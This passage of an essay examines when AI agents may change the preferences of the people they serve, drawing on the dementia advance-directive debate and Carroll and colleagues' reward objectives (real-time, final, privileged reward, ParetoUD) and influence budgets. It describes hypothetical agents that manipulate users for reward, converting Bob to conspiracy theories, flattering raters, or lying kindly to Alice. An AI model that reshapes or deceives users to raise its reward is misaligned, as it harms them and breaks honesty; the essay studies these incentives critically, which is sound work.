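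However, Bykvist is advising people choosing between possible lives for themselves. An agent that applied his principle to other people would also have to ignore what Bob would have thought of the conspiracy theorist's life if he had stayed out of it. Ignoring such hypothetical views doesn't always leave a usable standard, either. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist uses the marriage case to show how hard it is to find a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it vary with the life chosen.

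Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for changing selves* treats a person as a collective of selves who take turns making decisions for all of them. The current self ought to take into account the values of future selves, and perhaps those of past selves, though it may give its own a bit more weight. *Prudence and past selves* (2018) also argues that we can benefit our past selves, which would give old desires more force than Parfit allows. On either view, the Alice who first asked for help with her diet might deserve a say. The case for including the Alice who would have taken up swimming is much harder to make, because she was never one of Alice's selves.

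### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors already have to choose between a patient's earlier and present wishes. People who can still make their own medical decisions sometimes leave instructions, called advance directives, for a time when they can't (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*). Dementia makes these instructions hard to apply, because the patient may come to want something else.

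In *Advance directives in dementia care*, Shelton and Geppert (2024) retell a case that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia. She spends hours happily looking at the same magazines, eats heartily and enjoys the people around her. Years earlier, she made clear that she did not want her life extended in any way if she developed advanced dementia. If she gets pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, should her doctors withhold them?

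Dworkin would respect the directive. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as Margo's pleasure in her magazines, from critical interests, which leave a person genuinely worse off if unmet. Dworkin generally ranks critical interests higher.

Dworkin also argues from autonomy. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) considers two accounts of why we let people make their own decisions. On the evidentiary view, we do so because people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejects this view because we also let people act against what they themselves take to be their interests, as many smokers do. He prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy allows people to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. People with serious dementia have lost this ability, so he thinks their present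 choices lack the authority of autonomy, although they keep a right to care that serves their interests. He thinks their earlier choices have that authority because they were part of shaping a life, including how it would end. He calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man begs for blood while in his right mind, Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone is confident he will be appalled tomorrow. If he begs for it while temporarily deranged, Dworkin would withhold it. The man will regret the transfusion in both cases, so predicted regret can't explain why Dworkin treats them differently. The difference is that only in the first case was the man still in charge of his life when he changed his mind.

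Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences". If a patient signed an instruction against life-prolonging treatment while competent, and now has dementia and pleads for that treatment, Dworkin's argument implies that respect for his autonomy requires his doctors to withhold it. They may have other good reasons to treat him, but doing so would violate his autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, sides more with the patient. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. One of her reasons, given in the University of Virginia School of Law report *Dresser: Complete Autonomy Not the Solution for Dementia Patients*, is that people who write directives may not foresee how they would experience life with dementia. She adds that directives are often brief and give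 little specific advice. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she also appeals to the duty to safeguard people living with disabilities, which she thinks limits how far a directive should control their care.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska finds most of Dworkin's ideas well founded but disputes his claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. In her view, many of them may still be able to value things. *Who decides now?* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Justice, explains that she means caring about something in a lasting and meaningful way, which doesn't require a grasp of one's life as a whole. If a patient can do that, respecting their current interests does not threaten their autonomy. Walsh writes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that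 the standard view among philosophers favours the directive, while clinical practice favours the patient's present preferences. Walsh thinks the philosophers' view is inadequate.

The comparison with AI agents partly holds. A doctor who follows Margo's directive and an assistant that serves the uninfluenced Alice both act on preferences that the person in front of them doesn't share. The justification in both cases is that something has happened to the person to make their present preferences a poor guide. Dresser's worry about foresight also applies, since the uninfluenced Derek knows as little about being a poet as Margo knew about living with dementia.

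But Margo existed, thought about her future and chose to bind her later self, whereas the uninfluenced Alice never chose anything. Dworkin insists that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision, made with the patient's present circumstances in mind. A guess at what the patient would have chosen isn't enough, even if it fits their character perfectly, because autonomy is meant to let people construct their own lives, not to let others do it for them. He allows that such a guess may help establish the patient's best interests. By the same reasoning, a prediction of what the uninfluenced Alice would want is at most evidence about what would be good for the actual Alice, and it lacks the authority of an instruction.

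Alice's first request to her assistant is much more like a directive, since she told it to refuse the kind of order she later placed. The dementia debate therefore lends more support to the former person than to the uninfluenced one. Even so, Dworkin's argument suggests that Alice can cancel her instruction because she is competent, like the Witness who begs for blood while in his right mind. Anyone who rejects that conclusion would have to show that the assistant had damaged her capacity to decide, and worrying less about her health does not amount to such damage.

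Another difference between Margo's case and Alice's counts against serving Alice as she now is. Alice's assistant caused the contentment it is now rewarded for, whereas Margo's doctors did not cause her dementia and earn nothing extra from her contentment.

### When the actual person is the judge

Real-time reward does well by Derek and Charlie, but Bob's case shows what is wrong with it. His first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 and each later one +100, against 10 for every step at which the system leaves him alone. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns

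$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200,$$

while doing nothing earns $10H$. Influence pays when $100H - 200 > 10H$, which means when $H$ is greater than about 2.2.

| Horizon (steps) | Show conspiracy theories throughout | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob at once and keep him converted. By the same arithmetic, an AI trainer nudges tired Diana off her couch. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because users click according to their tastes at the time.

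Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases in which the person has two possible states of mind, no action has a random outcome, and the person can't return to the first state after leaving it. If the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could ever earn without it, real-time reward will favour influence once the horizon is long enough. Any initial loss is eventually outweighed, because it happens once and the gain recurs at every later step. Bob can revert, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but his case follows the same pattern. Compared with leaving him alone, converting him loses the agent 110 in reward on the first step and gains it an extra 90 on each step after that.

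A defender of real-time reward could accept the result. If the numbers are right, Bob gains more from his new interest than he lost at the start, and it is his life. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's satisfaction over time and compare the ratings of different selves on a single scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The defender might then say that if Bob's conversion were so bad, he would have rated the first exposure lower. But the rating he would need to prevent his conversion depends on how far ahead the system plans. It would have to be below −800 for ten steps and below −8,900 for a hundred. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

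Real-time reward can go wrong even when all of a person's possible selves agree on the best policy. Suppose a gloomy woman rates good films at 2 and bad films at 1, and that watching one bad film would make her permanently cheerful, so that she would then rate good films at 20 and bad ones at 10. Both versions of her want only good films. Over two evenings, two good films earn a total of 4, but a bad film followed by a good one earns 21, so a system maximizing real-time reward shows her the bad one first.

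Final reward, another objective that Carroll and colleagues compare, serves the person as they are now by scoring every step according to the preferences they end up with. People often judge better in hindsight, but this objective removes the only penalty for converting Bob, because once converted he approves of what the system did to him. His first exposure now scores 100 instead of −100, so influencing him increases the reward even when the horizon is a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. They suggest this may help explain why such models learn to flatter.

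### Why short horizons do not solve the problem

Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps ahead, so an obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon. This helps with some kinds of influence, since an agent can't learn a ten-step scheme in training if its rewards stop after five steps. Carroll and colleagues expect that as the horizon grows, many kinds of influence will become first possible and then worthwhile.

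But a short horizon also leaves out later harm. Clickbait is one example, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Similarly, an agent that looks only one step ahead encourages Derek because he longs to be a poet, without accounting for his later unhappiness. A longer horizon therefore protects Derek, but it also puts Bob at risk.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
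| Real-time reward, long horizon | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Real-time reward, one step | Leaves him alone, unless he already believes | Makes him a poet | Indifferent between leaving him alone and making him anxious |
| Natural-shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Makes him anxious |

Shortening an agent's horizon can make things worse. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step if it leaves the person alone. Influencing them takes two steps, at −10 each, after which the reward starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step. Over five steps, influence yields a total of 4 and leaving the person alone yields 5. Over six steps, the totals are 10 and 6, and influence continues to yield more up to fifteen steps, where the totals are 19 and 15. At sixteen steps, leaving the person alone yields more again, 16 against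 15. A cautious designer who cut the horizon from twenty steps to ten would therefore create the incentive they were trying to prevent. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence yields more at every odd horizon and at no even one, though they don't expect to meet anything like it in practice.

Real systems can influence people in several ways at once, and each may be rewarded over a different time horizon. If designers lengthen a recommender's horizon to discourage clickbait, it could learn to make habit-forming recommendations, which may bring even higher reward. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and leave open whether today's recommenders find such long-term strategies. It can also be hard to tell whether a system really optimizes only for the short term.

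A stricter remedy still lets the actual person judge, however far ahead the agent plans, but allows only policies under which their preferences develop as they would have without the agent. This constrained version of real-time reward protects Bob without making Derek a poet or Charlie anxious. It does so mainly by preventing the agent from acting, since in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy under the constraint is to do nothing.

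## Views that would let some influence back in

Forbidding an agent to influence anyone protects Bob, but it rules out most of what a good teacher does. Carroll and colleagues note that for educational assistants and therapy chatbots, beneficial influence may be the main reason to build the system. A designer who wants to allow such influence needs a better judge of it than the person the agent has already changed. Some philosophers would appoint the person as they would be with better information. Carroll and colleagues propose giving every version of the person a veto.

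### The person with better information

Suppose a pupil finds the piano dull and would give it up if left alone. Her AI tutor makes the lessons interesting, and three years later she loves playing and is glad she carried on. Without the tutor's influence, she would still see no point in the lessons. But Bob, once converted, is just as glad of his conspiracy theories, so being glad doesn't distinguish the two cases. Informed-desire accounts, which tie a person's good to what they would want if they knew more, offer a way to tell them apart, because the pupil has learned something true about what playing music is like, whereas Bob has come to believe things that are false.

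Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, developed one of these accounts in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available relevant information. The process may not use praise, rewards or anyone's prestige to change the desire. Twenty years earlier, in a passage that Carroll and colleagues quote, Brandt had described an ideal moral judge as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, but "otherwise normal".

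Alice's contentment could pass or fail Brandt's test. If she would start worrying again after thinking hard about what her diet is doing to her, her new taste for burgers fails. If the facts show that her worries were exaggerated, the taste may pass, even though the assistant caused it.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) instead asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Lonnie-Plus, who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because a fully informed person has different needs. A version of the pupil who already knew everything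 about the piano would not want lessons for herself, but she might want the actual pupil to have them.

On questions about music, the pupil who has taken the lessons is closer to Railton's ideal judge than the pupil who hasn't, so her opinion has an authority that gratitude alone would not give it. On this view, a tutor may also work towards preferences that the pupil doesn't have yet and would never have developed alone. There is some evidence that information changes what learners want. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that mistaken folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

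Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so a helper who knows where it is should give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do the same for humanity. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, explains that Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to build an AI around people's current wishes, because people are often confused, inconsistent and self-destructive. His proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to one person.

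In Carroll and colleagues' model, all these views correspond to an objective they call privileged reward. The designer picks one state of mind, $\theta^*$, and lets it judge every step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

They put Yudkowsky's proposal under this heading, along with methods that try to correct for human biases when learning what people want. Such a method might conclude that someone who ate a doughnut after saying they would refuse it did not really prefer to eat it. The agent cannot influence the privileged judge, just as it cannot influence the uninfluenced person. But if the well-informed Alice thinks the actual Alice would be better off with different tastes, the agent has a reason to change them.

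### Rosati's objection

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that there may be no single informed standpoint from which to judge all the lives a person could lead. To know what a life is like, a person needs the temperament and concerns of somebody who lives it, not just a description. But some of these traits are incompatible. For example, nobody can appreciate solitude as a hermit does and company as a socialite does at the same time.

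Living the lives one after another doesn't solve the problem, because each life changes the person who lives the next. A former soldier, for instance, may find life in a monastery peaceful, where someone who went there first would find it merely quiet. David Sobel, who raised similar difficulties in 1994, considered a version in which the person forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. But the person would still have to judge all those memories from one point of view, and it is unclear whose. Rosati also doubts that a being who had absorbed so much would still be recognisably the same person. If it were not, it is hard to see why its advice should bind the original person.

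The objection applies to the pupil too. After three years of lessons she knows more about the piano, but less about rugby than she would if she had spent those afternoons on the pitch. A pupil who had taken up rugby might be equally glad of it. Both would have learned something true, but about different lives. If the tutor treats the pianist as the informed judge, it has already decided which kind of education counts. *Positive Alignment* avoids relying on such a judge because it doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

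Rosati's argument is much weaker when the choice is small. Lonnie doesn't have to live several lives to find out that milk will make him sick. An agent can correct a mistake about a drink, a route or a medicine without knowing what an ideally informed person would think of everything else. Kanwal and Tran's rule of epistemic integrity is similarly modest. It requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences never increase. The rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreements, and it also allows the system to help reduce these errors where the evidence is good.

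An agent can sometimes help people choose better without teaching them anything. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver choosing between three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. If a map service shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly, though her preferences haven't changed. Informed-desire accounts look strongest in cases like this, where the person already has a goal and is mistaken about how to reach it, and are weakest where the agent would help decide what sort of person somebody becomes.

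### Who works out what the informed person wants?

Even if a single informed standpoint exists, somebody has to find out what the person would want from it. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to do this. The designer could observe the actual person and correct for their errors, which requires a theory of how people go wrong. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that no method can learn people's biases in general, and they think writing those biases down by hand would be very hard. The designer could instead put the person into the ideal state and ask them, but no real person can reach that state. Roderick Firth, who proposed a similar ideal observer in 1952, said the observer would have to be omniscient.

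The designer must therefore rely on a guess, and anyone who distrusts the agent's influence will ask who made that guess. Carroll and colleagues warn that it may be paternalistic for the AI trainer to nudge Diana, the tired woman on the couch, to exercise for the sake of her energised "higher self", because she might be right not to want to be bothered. Railton's account can be partly defended against this charge, because it concerns what would be good for Lonnie and doesn't say that a stranger may take the milk out of his hand. An agent that maximises privileged reward doesn't make this distinction, so it will take the milk away unless Lonnie-Plus objects to that kind of interference.

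A defender could reply that well-informed people usually would object. Most adults know that they make mistakes and still want to run their own lives. But then the person's freedom depends on the result of the agent's calculation. *Position* (2026), which proposes aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, raises this problem for Yudkowsky's proposal. If the AI concluded that idealised people would endorse a kindly deception, it would deceive the actual people. For example, a well-informed Alice might know that her illness is incurable and decide that the actual Alice would be happier not knowing. The agent would then lie to comfort Alice, and her anger on finding out would not show that it had miscalculated.

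*Position* would therefore require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules whatever anyone turns out to want. It argues that almost any goal needs these in order to succeed. Accuracy and competence are already part of the idea of knowing more and thinking faster, and developers can check for them today. Requiring honesty would stop the agent from lying to Alice, but an honest tutor could still press piano lessons on a child who keeps asking to leave.

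### Serving one set of preferences can replace it

Even if the designer knows which preferences to privilege, the agent may still change them, because the objective rewards outcomes that the privileged self would rate highly, whether or not the actual person still shares that self's preferences. Carroll and colleagues find this with Charlie, who always falls one unit short of his target. An agent that serves the Charlie who wants two units raises his target to three, as happens under natural-shifts reward. An agent that serves the Charlie who wants three raises it to four. Derek's assistant also changed the preferences it was built to serve when it made him a poet and he came to hate poetry.

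The piano tutor could go wrong in this way too. Suppose the well-informed pupil would most like to become a concert pianist, and the surest route is years of drilling that would make the actual pupil hate music. An agent that scores only the career would choose the drilling. Railton's informed judge would presumably care about the pupil's misery, because she is judging what she would want for the actual pupil. But in the formula, the judge rates only states of the world and the agent's actions, so the misery would count only if the designer included it in the state of the world. The agent would then have a reason to manage the pupil's feelings as well as her playing. The finding is therefore a stronger objection to the objective than to the philosophy behind it.

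### A veto for every self

The second proposal doesn't look for a best judge. Carroll and colleagues ask instead whether a policy would leave the person better off than if the system did not exist, according to every version of the person that any policy could bring about. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect when state of mind $\theta$ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

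$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no party would do better by walking away. Here the parties are the different people that one person could become.

Doing nothing always passes this test, because the test compares each policy with doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require the agent to choose a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD. An agent that follows it does nothing only if it can't find an improvement that every self would accept.

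They illustrate the objective with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can convince Taylor to take up either career, or it can leave Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor would be equally happy with both careers, while a Taylor who took up one of them would prefer that one. No policy is best for all three Taylors, but they agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The numbers below are made up to fit this description.

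| Who judges | Convince Taylor to cook | Convince Taylor to teach | Leave Taylor stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Taylor the cook | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor the teacher | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Both careers are better than inaction for all three of Taylor's selves, so the agent may persuade Taylor to take up either one, but it must not leave Taylor stuck. The agent can change what Taylor wants without anyone having to decide whether cooking is more worthwhile than teaching. By contrast, an agent that had to let preferences develop as they would have without it could not talk Taylor into anything if its plans covered the time after Taylor's mind had changed.

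ParetoUD also has an advantage over adding up a person's satisfaction over time. It compares each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings, so the verdicts would be the same if Taylor the teacher multiplied every rating by a hundred. The two Bobs could not get their way by exaggerating, as they could when the agent added their scores together. The rule also protects the gloomy woman whom a single bad film would have made permanently cheerful. Both versions of her prefer good films, so if good films are the default, the system is not allowed to show her the bad one.

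Song and colleagues set a similar standard for a system that serves many people at once. They say an algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type of user does better with it than alone, and they show that in some cases only an algorithm whose recommendations are partly random can do this. Their users each have their own life, whereas Taylor's possible selves share a single life that at most one of them will live.

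### How often the veto leaves only inaction

Taylor's case works because nobody in it wants to stay stuck. Carroll and colleagues also worked out the best policies for five other examples, under both ParetoUD and the no-influence constraint. Four are already familiar, and the fifth concerns a website that can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait, which the reader enjoys at first and then learns to distrust. They treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranked items by readers' votes would probably show it, but they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

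| Example | Under the no-influence constraint | Under ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek the would-be poet | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| The news reader | Show ordinary news, the default | Show ordinary news, the default |
| Diana on the couch | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| Charlie and his water | Leave him alone | Make him anxious enough to aim for three units |

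The no-influence constraint leads to inaction in all five cases, and ParetoUD leads to it in four. Inaction is often right. Carroll and colleagues judge it desirable for Bob, Derek and the news reader, and more or less desirable for Diana. But a designer would have built Diana's trainer to get her to exercise, and it never does so under either rule.

The exception is awkward for ParetoUD because the influence it permits is hard to defend. Charlie's present self wants two units a day, so he approves of a policy that gets him there. The anxious Charlie, who aims for three, also thinks two units better than one. His anxiety takes 4 points a day off his rating, but he subtracts the same 4 points when he rates a life in which the agent had left him alone, so the loss cancels out of his comparison. No self objects to becoming anxious, because each self judges only what happens in the world and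 treats its own state of mind as given. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as guaranteeing no harm to any self, but here the harm lies in the change from one self to another.

Another problem is that the list of selves includes everyone the agent could turn the person into, even by means it would never use. Suppose the agent could persuade Taylor to be content doing nothing. That Taylor would prefer inaction to either career and would veto both, even though the agent does not intend to create that self. A more persuasive agent could create more selves, so it is allowed to do less. A designer could exclude the selves that only manipulation could produce, but this would require deciding which influence is legitimate, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

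Adding the well-informed person to the list wouldn't help either. Carroll and colleagues note that designers may include states of mind that nobody could reach in practice. But adding a self makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy, because that self can also refuse. The ideally informed pupil might strongly favor the piano, but she could not overrule the pupil who finds it dull.

The designer also needs to know what all these selves would say. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if different people can share a state of mind, a system could learn Taylor the cook's preferences from people who are already cooks. This could work for common careers, but it would work less well for states of mind that only a new and very persuasive AI system could bring about, because the system would have nobody to learn from.

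Kanwal and Tran conclude that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that a rule designed to satisfy everyone becomes trivial unless it includes some view of which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very cautious, perhaps too cautious to be practical. They add that developers should reconsider building a system if nothing it can do is unambiguously good. This advice is reasonable for a feed that serves Bob conspiracy theories but less convincing for a piano tutor, because a pupil's reluctance to attend lessons is not usually a reason to stop offering them.

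ParetoUD is more useful for clearing policies than for condemning them. If every self prefers a policy to inaction, the designer has a good defence of it, provided that the change of mind does no harm of its own. If one self objects, the rule does not distinguish between an objection from someone who has not yet had the lesson and one from someone who should never have existed.

### Asking permission

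The simplest view allows influence that the person asks for, as when a pupil asks to be taught. If Alice told her assistant that her worries were ruining her life and asked for help letting go of them, soothing her would be the service she requested. Consent in this sense has to come from a real person at a particular time. An ideally informed Alice and a list of possible Alices are only predictions of what somebody would accept.

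Philosophers have debated similar questions about nudges, which steer people towards one option by slightly changing how an institution presents a choice. Carroll and colleagues describe two proposals. L.A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replies that a manipulative nudge may also change how people judge it, and suggests asking whether they would approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test from a single nudge to an agent's whole policy.

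Consent is stronger than approval afterwards, but an agent can influence consent too. If the agent gains by soothing Alice, it has a reason to talk her into agreeing to be soothed. One safeguard is to count only consent she gave before the agent had any influence over her. Another is to ask whether she would have consented without its influence. This second safeguard still relies on a hypothetical uninfluenced Alice, but she decides only whether the agent may try to change the real Alice's mind, instead of judging every meal.

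Consent also has to be to something fairly definite. Someone who signs up for piano lessons accepts that their taste in music may change, but hasn't agreed to a change in their politics. They also can't know exactly what it will be like to care about music as a pianist does, just as people who write advance directives can't fully imagine life with dementia. Even so, most teaching is acceptable because the student can stop. A pupil who dislikes how the lessons are changing her can leave, so her consent means more if she stays.

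Some people want the opposite, a helper who will not let them stop. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who enforce rules on themselves and may need somebody else to hold them to their plans. Alice's first instruction about her diet was a rule of this kind. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI assistant could enforce such rules well, since it can commit itself to carrying out a plan in a way that people can't. But this assumes that the person can't switch it off. Such an assistant might keep Alice to her diet, but she would have no protection if it had misunderstood her.

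Reward functions in their model rate what happens in the world, so they can capture a person's views about influence, including permission, only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate the change from one state of mind to another. Alice could then welcome worrying less because of good medical advice, but not because of flattery. Charlie could object to becoming anxious, which none of his selves can do under ParetoUD.

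### What people say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, offer some evidence about whether people would grant such permission. They sorted answers from an earlier survey, PRISM, by the values expressed. The survey had asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI language model and to describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. The trait people rejected most often was being "influential", meaning that the AI takes a position and tries to sway its users. Of the 282 people who brought it up, 265 (18% of all respondents) were against it, 12 were for it, and 5 had mixed views.

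These figures don't show that 18% of people reject all influence, because the category also includes complaints about biased AI. Many people in it asked for neutral or impartial answers, and others wanted the AI to leave decisions to the user. Someone who objects to a slanted account of an election might still be happy for an AI tutor to change their mind about algebra. Some requests for influence also appear in other categories. One participant, whom the researchers cite as an example of wanting a caring AI, asked it to encourage people to care about others and all life.

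The figures also don't show that the other 82% accept influence. The question did not mention influence, and the answers averaged only 40 words, so they record what came to mind first. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and few came from the Global South. Sorting the answers also required some judgment. A second person who independently sorted a tenth of them agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

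The conditions participants attached to their answers may be more useful to a designer than the percentage. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that participants often separated what an AI should do by default from what it may do on request. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". These conditions mostly concern style and content, so applying them to changes in people's preferences is an extrapolation. But they suggest a natural default that an agent should not try to change people's minds unless asked.

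### A budget for influence

Permission settles whether an agent may influence someone, but not how much. Kanwal and Tran propose a rule for this, which they call bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ with their expected preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

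Here $d$ measures the distance between the two, so $\Delta_\theta$ is the gap between the person with the agent and the person without it at time $t$. The agent then has to keep within two limits:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t.$$

$B$ is a budget for the agent's influence over the whole relationship, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap that applies at every step.

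Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much the pupil likes the piano, and that without a tutor she would stay at 2. The AI tutor raises her liking by one point a month until it reaches 6, where it stays. The gap is 1 in the first month, 2 in the second, 3 in the third, and 4 every month after that. If the budget is 30, the tutor uses it up by the end of the ninth month and breaks the rule in the tenth, although it has not changed her for half a year. A craze that raised her liking to 6 for one month and then vanished would have used only 4. Lasting changes therefore use the most budget, and both teachers and manipulators usually want their changes to last.

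Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. With a cap of 3, the pupil could never go above 5, however slowly she got there. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's. Using expected preferences also creates a loophole. If another pupil started at 5, and an agent was equally likely to push her up to 9 or down to 1, her expected preference would still be 5 and the formula would record no influence. A designer could fix both faults while keeping a limit.

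Kanwal and Tran combine the limit on influence with a rule they call reflective endorsement, which says that at the end of the period, the person should not wish things had gone differently in some readily available way. Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob looks back with approval. The limit helps by restricting how far the agent can move Bob before anyone asks his opinion. But it also brings back a problem with impact penalties, because an agent that has nearly used up its influence budget has a reason to discourage new interests such as Alice's swimming.

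Kanwal and Tran do not specify how large the limits should be. The person could set them. Alice might allow her assistant a lot of influence over her taste in food and none over her politics. This would make vague consent definite, although few people could say how many points of influence they would allow.

The choice of baseline matters more than the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran say that minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, but that in education the right one may be a human tutor. If a human tutor would also have brought the pupil to 6 in four months, the AI tutor has used none of its budget. An AI that taught her nothing would leave her at 2, increasingly far from the pupil she would have been with a human tutor, and would break the rule in the tenth month. The same lessons can therefore count as too much influence or as none, depending on the baseline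 the designer chooses. Kanwal and Tran also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences lead to harm, as in addiction or violence. An agent that stayed close to that baseline would do little to prevent the harm.

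## How far the uninfluenced person drifts from the real one

An agent that serves the uninfluenced person depends on the choice of baseline, as a budget for influence does. The designer has to choose a default behaviour for the agent and the moment from which the agent is imagined to be absent. That moment largely determines how far the uninfluenced person and the actual person can come to disagree.

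### When the forecast starts

Suppose a music service rates how much a listener enjoys each song. When she signs up, pop songs score 6 and jazz songs score 4. Then a fault in the service plays her a lot of jazz for a few weeks, and she comes to like it. Pop songs now score 3 and jazz songs score 8. An agent tied to her original tastes still plays pop, because 6 is more than 4, but she now gets only 3 from each song. An agent that starts from her present tastes plays jazz, and she gets 8.

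With the first agent, she loses 5 points a song for as long as her new tastes last. She loses nothing with the second, but it now serves her by a standard that was set by accident. If another fault narrowed her taste to a single trumpeter, the second agent would adopt that taste as its standard too.

A run-on baseline starts the forecast at the first meeting and never restarts it. The uninfluenced person at time $t$ is then a draw from

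$$P(\theta_t \mid \theta_0, \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the state of mind in which the agent first met the person. A stepwise baseline restarts the forecast at every decision, from the person's actual present state:

$$P(\theta_{t+n} \mid s_t, \theta_t, \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Unlike a person's starting preferences, the preferences they would have developed without the agent's influence can change over time. So if a listener has come to like jazz, what the agent recommends depends on whether they would have come to like it anyway.

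| Standard | The service's fault changed her tastes | A friend's records changed her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | Pop (she gets 3) | Pop (she gets 3) |
| Run-on baseline | Pop (she gets 3) | Jazz (she gets 8), if the forecast includes the friend |
| Stepwise baseline | Jazz (she gets 8) | Jazz (she gets 8) |

Only the run-on baseline treats the two causes differently, which is what someone worried about the agent's influence would want. But a forecast made on the day she signed up could not have included the friend's records, so the designer would have to redo the calculation later and work out which of her experiences would have happened without the service.

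Small changes add up to a large gap from a run-on baseline, but not from a stepwise one. Suppose the service accidentally raises her liking for jazz by 0.05 points a month. After five years, she is 3 points away from the listener a run-on baseline describes. A stepwise baseline that looks one month ahead never differs from her by more than 0.05 points, so the agent almost never has to disappoint her. But the stepwise baseline also gives her almost no protection, since her tastes still move by 3 points. The agent has no incentive to move them, but the calculation doesn't take into account where she began.

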